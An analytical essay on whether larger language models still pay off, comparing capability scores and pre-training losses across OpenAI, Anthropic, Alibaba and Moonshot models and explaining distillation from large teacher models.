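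OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a large model that newer methods soon overtook. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, it scores 2.09, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason. GPT-5 reached 2.65 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, an improvement about as large as a typical year's progress among the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's decision to put much more post-training into a smaller model.

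Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar comparison in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) looked at pre-training loss, which doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. A second column shows the finished models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

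| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, which fits the view that a larger model with a lower loss is more capable. But o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same pre-training loss, so reinforcement learning made the bigger difference. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

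Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with much less. The hypothetical training runs for a Qwen model with 5 trillion parameters also use less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't compare the sizes directly. But Claude Fable 5.2 leads Qwen4-Max by 22 points on the Intelligence Index, and Alibaba probably couldn't close that gap mainly by building a larger model.

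The independent evaluator METR reached a compatible result after reviewing Anthropic's internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and its best guess was that AI itself had sped up the research. It warned that the faster pace might apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade.

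### Size multiplied by efficiency

Size still matters. A better method lowers the compute needed for a given result, so a developer can either use less compute for the same result or build a stronger model. Moonshot did the latter with Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that its new architecture, training methods and data made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. Moonshot also increased the active parameters from 32.6 billion in Kimi K2 to 104 billion in Kimi K3. If both models had trained on the same number of tokens, Kimi K3 would have taken 3.2 times as much compute. With the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, that would be equivalent to about eight times the compute used to train Kimi K2.

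Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense model grows with the training budget, which suggests that some methods help more at larger scale. Rival labs can copy published methods, so a larger model can still set a lab apart.

OpenAI's recent results are the best evidence that stronger pre-training still matters. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of the company's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to one with a loss of about 0.76. This large improvement in mathematics coincided with a modest one in predicting text. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model gives the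 correct next token a typical probability of about 40% at a loss of 0.904 and about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

Zvi accepts Pachocki's account but doubts that it shows a causal link, because post-training and everything else were improving at the same time. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the lower loss came from larger models and how much from better data or methods. They support Liu's call for more investment in pre-training, but give weaker support for any particular number of parameters.

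If size and post-training multiply each other's benefits, the largest model should ideally get the most post-training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't do this with GPT-4.5 because scaling up post-training requires a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and high-quality data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Alibaba could face the same choice with Qwen4.5. If it rushes a 5-trillion-parameter model through post-training, that model could easily do worse than a smaller one with more post-training.

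### Large models as teachers

A very large model can also be useful if hardly anyone runs it, because smaller models can learn from it through a process called distillation. Ordinary training text provides only one next token at each point. After "The patient complained of chest", the text might continue with "pain". A large model can provide a probability for every token in the vocabulary, such as 85% for "pain", 9% for "tightness" and 4% for "discomfort". By training to match these numbers, a small model learns from a single example that all three words fit. Alternatively, the large model can write out solutions to problems, and the developer trains the small model on the correct ones.

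A large teacher model can generate training text for smaller models using far less compute than its own training took. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on one takes six. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens could therefore generate a trillion tokens of teaching material with (2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 36), or just under 1%, of its own training compute. The share of chip time would be higher, since chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. But Alibaba would need only enough hardware for a few copies of a 10-trillion-parameter teacher, and it could serve most customers with the smaller models.

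*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8-27B as distilled from the Max model. Alibaba has not confirmed this, though it would be unsurprising. If it is true, the small gap between the two models in August is partly a reason to build large models, though it is still a good reason for most developers to run the small one.

Distillation also makes the evidence on algorithmic progress harder to interpret. When a small model improves by learning from a large one, its own training compute stays low, so the improvement can show up as algorithmic progress in a calculation like that of Ho and colleagues. Some of the apparent progress may therefore depend on someone having trained a larger model first.

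Alibaba has less need for an enormous teacher model of its own as long as it can learn from stronger American models. Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Besides distilling American models, they adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work and train on the same kinds of tasks. If American labs held their models back for longer, a larger Qwen could partly make up for the loss, but it could pass on only the skills it had already learned.
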